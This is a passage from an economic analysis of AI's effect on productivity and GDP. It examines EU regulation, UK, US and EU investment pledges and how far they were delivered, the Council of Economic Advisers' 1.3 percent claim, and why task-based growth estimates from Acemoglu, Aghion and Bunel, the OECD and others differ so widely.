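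That would add roughly 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, a noticeable improvement on the 0.7 percent a year by which EU labour productivity has grown since 2015. But it would do little to close the gap Draghi describes, especially as American companies will also use AI.

The IMF's 1 percent estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP) and is based on each country's existing economic structure. If companies responded to higher efficiency by investing in the usual proportion, output would eventually rise by more, perhaps 1.5 percent. New industries would add to that. *Artificial intelligence and Europe's growth potential*, a summary by UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe, reports that AI could substantially raise annual productivity growth in the longer run by speeding up research, though the timing is uncertain. A government that planned around the 1 percent figure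 would therefore be planning for the near term and an economy much like today's.

The results also vary a lot between countries. Misch and colleagues expected richer countries to gain more, mainly because more of their people work in white-collar services. AI could therefore widen the gap between richer and poorer European countries even if they all followed the same strategy.

Misch and colleagues at the IMF also calculated that national and EU rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce the gains by over 30 percent, "if AI exposure were 50 percent lower" in the tasks, jobs and sectors that the rules affect. Exposure here means how much of the work AI can help with.

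The economists assumed the 50 percent figure to see what would follow, and did not measure it from companies' behaviour. If gains are proportional to exposure, and halving exposure in the affected work loses 30 percent of them, that work accounts for about 60 percent of total gains. A smaller assumed reduction would give a proportionally smaller loss.

| Assumed fall in exposure where rules apply | Share of AI gains lost | Productivity lost after five years | In an economy of €17 trillion |
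|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.3% | €51 billion a year |
| 25% | 15% | 0.15% | €26 billion a year |
| 10% | 6% | 0.06% | €10 billion a year |

Even the figure in the last row is more than 20 times the saving the Commission claimed for its AI Act changes. The comparison is unfair to the Commission in one way, because the IMF figure covers all kinds of national and EU rules, including licensing for doctors and lawyers, and the omnibus changed only a few of them. But it does show that the savings estimate is incomplete, because officials counted only the cost of filling in forms. If EU rules seriously damage growth, very little of the damage comes from that paperwork, and most comes from companies that decide against using AI.

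The AI Act could also raise growth by increasing trust in AI and so encouraging people to use it, as the European Commission expected when it first proposed the law. The Commission repeated that expectation in the omnibus document and accepted that later deadlines could slightly delay the benefit. It did not estimate how much trust would increase adoption or how much the compliance burden would reduce it. Without both estimates, nobody can say whether the Act raises or lowers growth.

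### Do the rules hold Europe back?

Many people in European politics and business think the EU's digital rules discourage investment. Draghi reported that over 60 percent of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until the drawbacks were better understood. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She thought the omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had only given Brussels more time. On this view, the small savings are a sign that the reform did too little. A company deciding whether to build a medical AI product in Europe needs to know whether it can get approval at all, which a later deadline doesn't settle.

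In the European Commission's consultations, companies that develop AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as the main obstacle to following the AI Act, followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized businesses, 30 percent had difficulty with that uncertainty and only 8 percent with bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures. Across all the groups it consulted, the Commission found support for targeted changes but little for a major overhaul. Respondents chose to take part, and the questions were about following the Act, so the answers don't cover companies that gave up on AI or moved abroad.

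*European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, a paper from IE University in Madrid, recommends simpler rules and more guidance for companies that want to use AI. It warns that deregulation could fragment Europe's laws further. This risk is real, because national governments could fill any gap the EU leaves with 27 different laws, making it harder for a start-up to sell across the continent.

Others put more weight on problems that have little to do with digital law. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2026) lists fragmented markets for services, scarce finance for innovation, regulation and rigid labour markets as four things that could limit the gains from AI. The IMF has also recommended affordable and reliable energy, according to UNRIC. Draghi's own figures also support this view. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones,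 and the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for the US. Data centres need a lot of electricity and young AI companies need a lot of capital, so both differences would still hurt European AI if the EU repealed the AI Act.

Cheap electricity and venture capital matter most for building AI, but a small manufacturer that wants to use existing software needs little of either. The European Commission found that many smaller companies feared AI was too complicated or expensive for them. It also found that farmers lacked time and skills and worried about who would be liable for mistakes. Liability depends partly on regulation, but clearer rules would probably help more here than fewer rules.

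In the Eurostat survey behind the 13.5 percent figure, AI adoption in 2024 ranged from about 28 percent of companies in Denmark to 3 percent in Romania. Both countries are under the same EU privacy law and AI Act, so EU rules can't explain this ninefold difference. Denmark has richer companies, better digital skills and more office work. The rules might still hold back every member state, which a comparison within the EU can't show. But Romania's adoption would have to grow several times over to reach the level Danish companies had already achieved under the same laws.

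## Investment pledges and what AI spending added to GDP

A pledge to build a data centre is easier to check than a forecast of GDP in 2034, because after two years we can see whether the company has built anything. In the first six weeks of 2025, the British government announced £14 billion of AI investment, President Trump hosted the launch of a $500 billion project called Stargate, and von der Leyen announced the €200 billion InvestAI initiative. Companies were to provide most of the money for all three.

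### What was in the British £39 billion

The UK government's launch-day press release described the £14 billion as "on top of" £25 billion from earlier announcements. Vantage, an American data-centre developer, accounted for over £12 billion. Nscale, a British company that builds computing capacity for AI, accounted for $2.5 billion, or about £2 billion. Those two sums make £14 billion. The third company, the IT services firm Kyndryl, gave no sum but planned to create up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool.

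The total of 13,250 jobs equals Vantage's 11,500, Kyndryl's 1,000 and 750 at the data centre Nscale planned in Loughton, Essex. The UK government said in another announcement that the 750 were construction jobs and that the finished site would have a further 250 permanent ones. The total therefore seems to include the temporary jobs at Loughton but leave out the permanent ones.

The press release also describes the £25 billion in two ways, first as investment announced at the International Investment Summit and later as all investment announced since the government took office in July 2024. The second is correct. The UK government's *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres*, from October 2024, shows that only £6.3 billion came from the summit. Most of the rest came from Blackstone and Amazon Web Services, which had announced their investments in September.

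| Company | Sum | What the company said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage | over £12 billion | "plans to invest" |
| Nscale | about £2 billion | over three years |
| Blackstone | £10 billion | in the North East of England |
| Amazon Web Services | £8 billion | planned over five years |
| CyrusOne | £2.5 billion | needs planning permission, could open by late 2028 |
| CloudHQ | £1.9 billion | already has planning permission |
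| ServiceNow | £1.15 billion | over five years, includes office space |
| CoreWeave | £0.75 billion | adds to £1 billion announced in May 2024 |

All of this is private money, and the pledges most likely to be met tend to be for investment that was already planned. CloudHQ was already developing its campus in Didcot when ministers announced it, so the project was likely to go ahead but owed little to the announcement. CyrusOne's investment was newer and depended on a planning decision. CoreWeave had the best record of delivery, having opened two large British data centres on schedule by January 2025.

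If the companies spent the whole £39 billion evenly over five years, they would invest about £8 billion a year, equal to 0.3 percent of British output in 2024, before subtracting imports. That is a useful amount of investment, but small compared with the growth effects ministers quoted the same day.

The public money was separate and much smaller. It included £2 billion to expand public computing capacity and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. Some of it produced results within a year. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI supercomputer began operating in July 2025, although the previous government had commissioned it.

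### What companies had built by late 2026

Vantage's main new British site is a former Ford engine plant in Bridgend, south Wales. Data Center Dynamics' *Vantage reveals plans for 10 building campus at former Ford car factory* describes a 10-to-15-year project, with construction starting in early 2026 and continuing in phases to 2040. The company received planning permission for the first phase in November 2025 (Kavanagh, 2025, *Vantage Data Centers gets green light for third Cardiff campus*). In September 2026, *A new industrial revolution is rising on south Wales's old factory floors* (Peters, 2026) still described the campus as "coming".

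In August 2026, nineteen months after Vantage's pledge, the AI cloud company Nebius agreed to lease capacity at Vantage's Newport campus (Vantage Data Centers, 2026). This was the first commercial commitment announced in the South Wales AI Growth Zone, one of the areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections. It was also Vantage's clearest success in Britain since the pledge, but the campus has been running since 2010.

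Nscale has had more trouble with its Loughton data centre, which in January 2025 it had a contract to build by 2026. That September Microsoft included a supercomputer at the site, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, in its own $30 billion British investment, so one site contributed to two headline totals. On 3 October 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that Nscale couldn't get enough electricity from the grid. Two weeks later Microsoft had left the project, according to *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) explained that the grid connection, due by the end of 2026, will not arrive until the 2030s.

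Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton, although the project is late and no longer has the customer that was going to pay for its supercomputer. The technology news site Sifted reports that Nscale has discussed replacing the 90-megawatt connection with fuel cells from the American company Bloom Energy. Sifted also cited data from the research firm Sightline Climate suggesting that 26 percent of data centre capacity was late in 2025.

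The government's own account was more optimistic. *One Year On*, its January 2026 update on Clifford's plan, credits five AI Growth Zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. Yet it also lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, and says a new unit will arrange power, planning permission and customers ("offtake"). A project needs all three before it can go ahead. The update's other headline figure, that the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments, measures what officials did rather than how much companies built.

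The £28.2 billion probably overlaps with the earlier totals as well. Energy Connects' *UK Plans £10 Billion Wales Data-Center Hub in AI Push* reported in November 2025 that Vantage would spend £10 billion in south Wales. If this is part of the £12 billion Vantage had already pledged, adding the Growth Zone figure to the £39 billion counts the £10 billion twice.

Britain's queue for electricity connections shows that developers can announce data centres without committing much money. Ingham reported that the capacity large electricity users had contracted to connect rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centres accounting for at least 80 gigawatts. In July 2026 the energy regulator Ofgem proposed charging developers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection, and refunding the money once the site has power. Ofgem put this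 at 2.5 to 7.5 percent of average project costs, which implies a cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. At that price, the 80 gigawatts of data centres in the queue would cost £760 billion, almost 20 times the pledges that ministers had announced by January 2025.

Companies will not build most of that. The proposed fee for a site the size of Loughton would be between £21 million and £64 million, and a developer that left the queue early would lose it. A pledge backed by such a fee would deserve more trust than one made only in a press release.

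### Stargate and InvestAI

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, six months before his AI plan. The initial shareholders were OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. They intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. None of the money was federal, and not all of the spending was new, since construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. The pledge was more specific than most, but the founders had not raised most of the money when they announced it.

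Builders have since started work on several other sites. Construction Owners' *Vantage Breaks Ground on 1.4GW Texas Data Center Campus* (2025) covers a campus in Shackelford County that is part of Stargate's expansion. Vantage started work there a month after it received permission for the first phase at Bridgend. Obando's *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (2026) reported in June 2026 on another campus, in Michigan, where about 700 union tradespeople will work. These projects make Stargate more solid than the British pledges. But the Michigan campus's $16 billion is only about 3 percent of Stargate's $500 billion, and a groundbreaking doesn't show that the owners have the money to finish.

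Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion investment plan, in Paris on 11 February 2025. A group of companies and investors said they had set aside €150 billion of this for AI in Europe over five years. She wanted to add €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for the "gigafactories" that the Commission later included in its AI Continent Action Plan. The Commission's first contribution was to be redirected from existing EU programmes.

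By June 2025, companies and public bodies had sent the Commission 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building gigafactories. The formal competition for sites slipped into 2026. The Commission's word "mobilise" was accurate for InvestAI's €200 billion, since it had never promised to spend that sum itself. That total is small next to the extra €750 to 800 billion a year that Draghi thought Europe needed, especially as InvestAI spreads its money over several years.

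### How a data centre enters GDP

Economists can measure GDP by adding up what people spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

A data centre counts as investment while the developer builds and equips it. Imported servers are added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, so only what the country produces itself, such as construction work and engineers' time, raises GDP.

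This spending adds to growth only in years when it rises. Suppose an economy has never built a data centre and produces a steady 1,000 units a year of everything else. Companies then build data centres for four years and import half of what they need.

| Year | Spending on data centres | Produced at home | Effect on that year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | about +0.5 points |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | about +0.5 points |
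| 3 | 20 | 10 | none |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | about −0.5 points |

In year three the companies spend as much as they did in year two, so growth falls back to zero. In year four they keep building but spend less, so the economy shrinks.

The contribution to GDP doesn't depend on whether the data centres are useful. Productivity gains come later, when customers use the computers to produce more, and those gains may be in another country. If a solicitor in Leeds works faster with a model that runs in Texas, British productivity rises without a British data centre. GDP is also a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract wear and tear. When a company replaces worn-out chips after five years, the replacements count as investment again.

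Imports probably make up a large share of the spending. Stargate's founders planned 10 gigawatts of capacity for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt is about $13 billion per gigawatt, and probably covers buildings and power equipment but not computers. The Michigan site's cost is consistent with this, at $16 billion for a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. On these rough numbers, computers account for around three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of their advanced chips come from Taiwan.

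### The claim of 1.3 percent

The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in January 2026 that AI-related investment had raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" in its table of AI's effects. It gave no source or method for the 1.3 percent.

The figure can be reconstructed from other numbers in the paper. Investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in that half-year, and it makes up a quarter of all investment. Private fixed investment is about 18 percent of American GDP, so this category is about 4.5 percent of GDP. Multiplying 28 percent by 4.5 percent gives 1.26 percentage points, very close to the Council's figure, which suggests that the Council counted the whole category as AI, including ordinary office software, and did not subtract imports.

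The 1.3 percent is an annualised rate and covers only half a year, so the increase in GDP by the end of June was about 0.65 percent, but a footnote in the paper describes the 1.3 percent as an effect "on the level of GDP". The dollar figures imply an even smaller effect. The Council reports that yearly spending in this category was more than $125 billion higher in the second quarter than at the end of 2024, which is about 0.4 percent of a $30 trillion economy. The 28 percent is larger partly because it adjusts for the falling price of computing power.

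Businesses would have bought more software and computers even without an AI boom. This category grew by 5.5 percent in 2024, so the next table counts only growth above that rate as AI. It then applies two assumed import shares, and the last row uses the rough cost split from Stargate and Ofgem.

| What the figure includes | Points of growth, annualised | Rise in GDP by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Council's claim | 1.3 | 0.65% |
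| Only growth above the 2024 pace | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| The same, if half is imported | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| The same, if three quarters is imported | 0.25 | 0.12% |

Economists who subtracted imports got similar or lower results. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners put the net contribution at 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points over the first three quarters of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, thought it was close to zero for the year, because much of the spending added to output in Taiwan and South Korea.

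The lowest estimates in the Council's table are Acemoglu's 0.9 to 1.6 percent and Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent, both for the level of GDP after ten years. The actual rise of 0.65 percent is below both, even before subtracting imports. Taken at face value, 1.3 percent would be below Penn Wharton's estimate and the top of Acemoglu's range.

A larger investment figure wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the low estimates are of productivity gains. The Council acknowledged in the same footnote that its figure excluded such gains. Companies could spend 2 percent of GDP on data centres that nobody ends up using, and GDP would still rise during construction and fall back afterwards. The Council's table includes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise world GDP by 7 percent, yet the bank's chief economist found that American AI investment contributed almost nothing to GDP in 2025.

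The Council also compared the 1.3 percent with American railroad investment, which rose from 0.2 percent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 percent in 1854. But the railroad figures are shares of GDP, while the 1.3 percent is a contribution to growth. The comparable share is about 4.5 percent for all information equipment and software, or 0.4 percent for the increase since the end of 2024. AI's share lies between the two, so the AI boom could well be as large as the railroad boom, but the Council's figure doesn't establish that.

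### Why the low estimates might still be wrong

The Council could have made a better argument, which is that companies invest because they expect to earn the money back, so very high spending is evidence of what well-informed people think AI is worth. By late 2026 that spending was far higher than in the period the Council studied. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to figures in Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. They had spent about $410 billion in 2025.

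If the assets lose an eighth of their value each year and investors want a return of 8 percent, a year's spending of $740 billion has to bring in about $150 billion annually, and three such years about $450 billion. In a $30 trillion economy, Acemoglu's range amounts to $270 billion to $480 billion a year. Three years of spending at the 2026 pace would therefore need to earn roughly as much as the whole gain he expects from AI, leaving little for the businesses and people who use it. If investors are right to expect that return, low estimates like his understate the gain.

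The 1.3 percent also looks more relevant if the pace lasts, because investment that added that much each year would pass the top of Acemoglu's range after about 15 months, though it would still be spending rather than a return. Subtracting imports can understate America's gain, because part of the price of a server assembled in Taiwan goes to Nvidia, which designs its chips in California.

This is reasonable evidence against the lowest estimates, but it doesn't rule them out. AI companies sell worldwide, so their revenue doesn't have to come from American productivity. Some of it will come at the expense of other firms, as when advertisers move budgets from one platform to another. Investors also make mistakes together. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed for years, and many went bankrupt, although the cable was useful later. A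 technology company may also overspend knowingly, because its managers fear missing AI more than wasting some money on it.

### Borrowing in late 2026

When companies pay for data centres out of profits, even large losses hurt only their shareholders, but borrowing spreads the losses more widely. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank has warned that AI borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips, so some of the demand depends on the chipmaker's own money.

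Nscale shows how a government's pledge can depend on this kind of finance. Nvidia, one of its backers, also makes the chips Nscale planned to install at Loughton. According to Ingham, Nscale lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, while holding contracts with Microsoft worth $44 billion until 2033. The losses may be a normal cost of growing quickly if Microsoft keeps buying, but if it cuts back, Nscale will have much less money for projects in Britain or elsewhere.

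GDP figures would show little sign of such a reversal in advance, because they count a data centre in full whether or not its owner can repay the loan. If lenders became nervous and the four largest spenders returned to their 2025 budgets, those companies' investment would fall by about $330 billion. That is 1.1 percent of American GDP, but output would fall by less, because imports would also fall and some of the spending is abroad. Growth would be lower that year even if the AI already in use was making people more productive.

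## Why economists' estimates differ so widely, and what productivity data show

Data-centre spending can raise or lower GDP without making anyone more productive. The lasting gain from AI depends on how people use it, and economists' estimates of that gain range from less than 0.1 to more than 10 percentage points of growth a year. Many of these economists started from the same formula and relied on the same few experiments, but they disagreed about which numbers to put into the formula and, in the boldest forecasts, about whether it still works once machines can do most jobs.

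### The task-based formula

The formula comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu relied on a result called Hulten's theorem, which is simpler than it sounds. If a task accounts for 5 percent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5 percent and TFP rises by about the same amount. So an economist needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect, and how much it will save there. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set this out as the product of four numbers:

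TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is worth using × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the tasks' total cost

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 19.9 percent of the work in the economy, using researchers' ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up a lot. He then drew on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that American firms could use AI profitably for only 23 percent of suitable tasks. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6 percent as the share of all work for which AI could be used profitably.

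Acemoglu estimated the saving from AI by averaging the results of two experiments. Office professionals were 40 percent more productive at writing tasks with ChatGPT, and customer service agents were 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant, an average of 27 percent. Acemoglu put wages at 53.5 percent of a task's cost, according to the MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Because the 27 percent saving applies only to wages, it amounts to 14.4 percent of the total cost.

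4.6 percent of tasks × 14.4 percent saving = 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. In the example economy of 1,000 units, AI would take on 46 units' worth of work and save 6 to 7 of them. If investment rises in proportion, the GDP gain is 0.66 percent divided by labour's share of national income (about 60 percent), or 1.1 percent. This is within the range the Council of Economic Advisers listed for Acemoglu.

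### How much each number matters

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a result ten times as large, 6.8 percent over the decade or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour's share is 57%, not 53.5% | 0.70% |
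| Saving is 40%, not 27% | 0.98% |
| AI is worth using for 50% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 1.4% |
| 60% of tasks are exposed, not 20% | 2.0% |
| All four changes | 6.8% |

Changing any one input at most triples the total. The estimates differ tenfold because the formula multiplies the inputs together, so an economist who is slightly more optimistic about each one forecasts a much larger gain for the economy.

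Exposure matters most, and Aghion and Bunel had the weakest evidence for it. Their 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires, and they assumed that the exposed jobs' share of GDP would be similar. Their case on profitability was better. Acemoglu's 23 percent for the profitable share is based on AI prices at the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by 22 percent a year. The computer vision researchers projected that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs kept falling at that rate, and 80 percent if they halved every year.

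The disagreement about savings comes mainly from one experiment, in which programmers finished a JavaScript task 56 percent faster with AI. Acemoglu excluded it because, according to Aghion and Bunel, the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it, and also used a gain of 25 percent for the customer service agents because the agents kept improving after the first month.

Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 points a year, with the lowest value for every input, to 1.24 points, with the highest. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range. Aghion and Bunel compared their own estimate with two earlier technology booms. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Their estimate of 0.68 points is for TFP and corresponds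 to about 1.2 points of labour productivity, which lies between those two figures. The comparison can't show that AI is comparable to electricity, though. Growth also fell back after both booms, and Aghion and Bunel expected the same once the whole economy had adopted AI.

### Adoption, and what counts as a saving

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model in September 2025, stays closer to Acemoglu. It keeps the 23 percent and starts with a saving of 25 percent, which rises to 40 percent over the coming decades. But it puts exposure at 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same ratings.

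The doubling comes mostly from one category in a rating scale. The researchers who rated the tasks sorted them into five categories and gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. According to Penn Wharton, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of such a task. He counted only tasks where AI could do more than half, so he excluded the whole category. Penn Wharton used the original definition and counted these tasks at 70 percent. It seems to have been right about the definition, and this correction alone changes the result more than most disagreements about how good AI will become.

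Penn Wharton also multiplied its result by an adoption rate based on how quickly workers took up computers, the internet and cloud services, which spreads the gain over decades. It projects that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075, with the boost to growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

In January 2026 the British government adopted OECD estimates, which use a similar method but apply it to each industry separately. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, found that AI could help with 50 to 80 percent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, but only about 10 to 30 percent in industries such as farming and construction. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23 percent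 of the British one. They make up about 15 percent in Germany, Italy and Japan, which is one reason the OECD's range for Italy and Japan is only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

Filippucci and colleagues used an average saving of 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's, but treated all of it as a TFP gain. They reasoned that a worker who finishes a job faster also frees up the computer and the office space, which is fair for some jobs. Leaving out labour's share in this way nearly doubles the result.

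Their scenarios for adoption follow the spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) and mobile phones (fast). Between 30 and about 60 percent of firms in the leading countries use AI in their core business by 2034. The British government gave the medium scenario as a rise from 5 to 47 percent. If 40 percent of tasks are exposed, as Penn Wharton found for the US, the calculation is roughly:

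0.40 × 0.42 × 0.30 = 5 percent more TFP after ten years

The figure of 0.5 points a year is a reconstruction, but it is in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range that *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives for total factor productivity growth in the United States. The better-known range of 0.4 to 1.3 points is for labour productivity. The OECD's highest estimate for total factor productivity is 10 times Acemoglu's 0.07, not nearly 20 times, as a comparison with the 1.3 figure would suggest.

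Official AI adoption figures for Britain were missing or not comparable with other countries', so Filippucci and colleagues estimated its current adoption rate from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The government's figure of £55 billion to £140 billion therefore starts from an estimate of current AI use.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Where firms use AI | Saving | TFP, points a year |
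|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% of exposed tasks | 27% | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 40% | 23% of exposed tasks, phased in | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | depends on industry | 30 to 60% of firms by 2034 | 30% | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% of exposed tasks | 40% | 0.68 |

The method British officials used to convert the OECD's growth effects into pounds can also be applied to the other estimates in the table, if American inputs are a fair guide to Britain. Acemoglu's estimate would then be worth about £13 billion in 2030, and Aghion and Bunel's about £140 billion.

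Goldman Sachs's forecast, from 2023, is older than all of these. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, two of the bank's economists, estimated that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years. The ten years start when adoption becomes widespread, so the forecast has no fixed start date. The total gain would be 16 percent. If AI saves 40 percent of the labour on each task it takes on, it would have to take on about 40 percent of all the work in the economy to achieve this, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. AI could conceivably reach that share after a long period of adoption, but the forecast is a poor guide to the ten years after 2023.

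### Why some models give far larger numbers

The formula has an upper limit. If AI helped with every task in the economy and halved the labour cost of each, TFP would rise by about 30 percent and then stop rising. Forecasts of 10 percent annual growth depend on gains that produce further gains, and economists have described two ways this could happen.

One is that machines replace labour altogether. Suppose the invented economy uses 3,500 units of machines and buildings to produce its 1,000 units a year. It invests 250 units and loses 175 to wear and tear, so its capital grows by 75 units, or 2.1 percent. As long as people do most of the work, 2.1 percent more capital produces only about 0.7 percent more output, because there aren't enough workers to make full use of it. If machines can do everything, output grows by 2.1 percent every year, because the economy can build more machines to do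 the work.

Growth of 2.1 percent is not explosive. Much faster growth also requires better machines or more investment, as the table shows for an economy where machines do all the work.

| Yearly output from 3,500 units of capital | Share of output invested | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 46% |

The last row is close to Robin Hanson's figure of 45 percent a year, which differs greatly from the others in the Council's table. No economy has ever matched any of these rows, so the inputs are largely guesswork.

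The economists Jones and Tonetti give another reason why automation can matter more than a one-off saving suggests. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in the historical data the economists studied. Over a decade, that gap makes the machine more than 60 percent better relative to the person it replaced. Acemoglu assumes a fixed saving of 27 percent, which leaves out this later gain.

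The second way is through research. If AI speeds up discovery and some discoveries lead to better AI, growth can keep accelerating. Few people have estimated this effect for the next decade. Philippe Aghion, by then a Nobel laureate, tried in September 2026. He called his 0.68 percentage points a lower bound and thought new ideas could add at least another 0.4, for a total of about 1.08, according to TMTPost's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026). That total is still far below 10 percent.

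In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not." They are optimistic about AI and accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a better baseline and point out that even this would be massive. An economy growing 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years.

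In their view, double-digit growth would need several things to happen together. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest. AI-driven cyber incidents would have to leave most of the value intact, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively.

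The condition about spending is the least obvious. Suppose AI makes half of the work in an economy free, and customers want the products of both halves in fixed proportions. Everyone can move to the half that still needs people, so output doubles. After that, output grows only as fast as production in the half that AI can't do. Unlimited free legal advice, for example, would not replace the work of building houses, and people would spend their money on something other than advice.

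Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. That threshold is about three times their baseline, so they could win even if they had badly underestimated AI's effect on growth.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the most detailed attempt to put the modest and extreme views in one model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out what three sets of assumptions would mean for the US by 2030, but did not assign probabilities to them.

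| The US in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
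| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The MIT Stone Center shows that Acemoglu's formula gives almost exactly the figures in the TFP row for these inputs. The extreme scenario therefore depends on its assumptions about AI, not on unusual economic theory. It requires AI to do 30 percent of all work in the economy by 2030 and to more than double productivity in that work. By Korinek and colleagues' own estimate, AI was doing 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026.

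GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because of capital deepening. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56 percent more capital than it would without AI. Total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of that capital. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because workers such as plumbers and nursing assistants have become relatively scarce.

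Faster research adds little in the model, raising the stock of ideas by 0.6 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario and by less in the others. Korinek and colleagues assumed that research still depends on physical work, such as experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find. They also left out the possibility that research leads to more automation, and wrote that their figure is probably a lower bound. The model cannot produce the acceleration that would come from AI improving itself, so any such gains have to be included in the assumptions about how capable AI becomes.

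Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario. But the answers varied widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time on tasks that suit it and 49 percent expecting it to cut the time by at least half.

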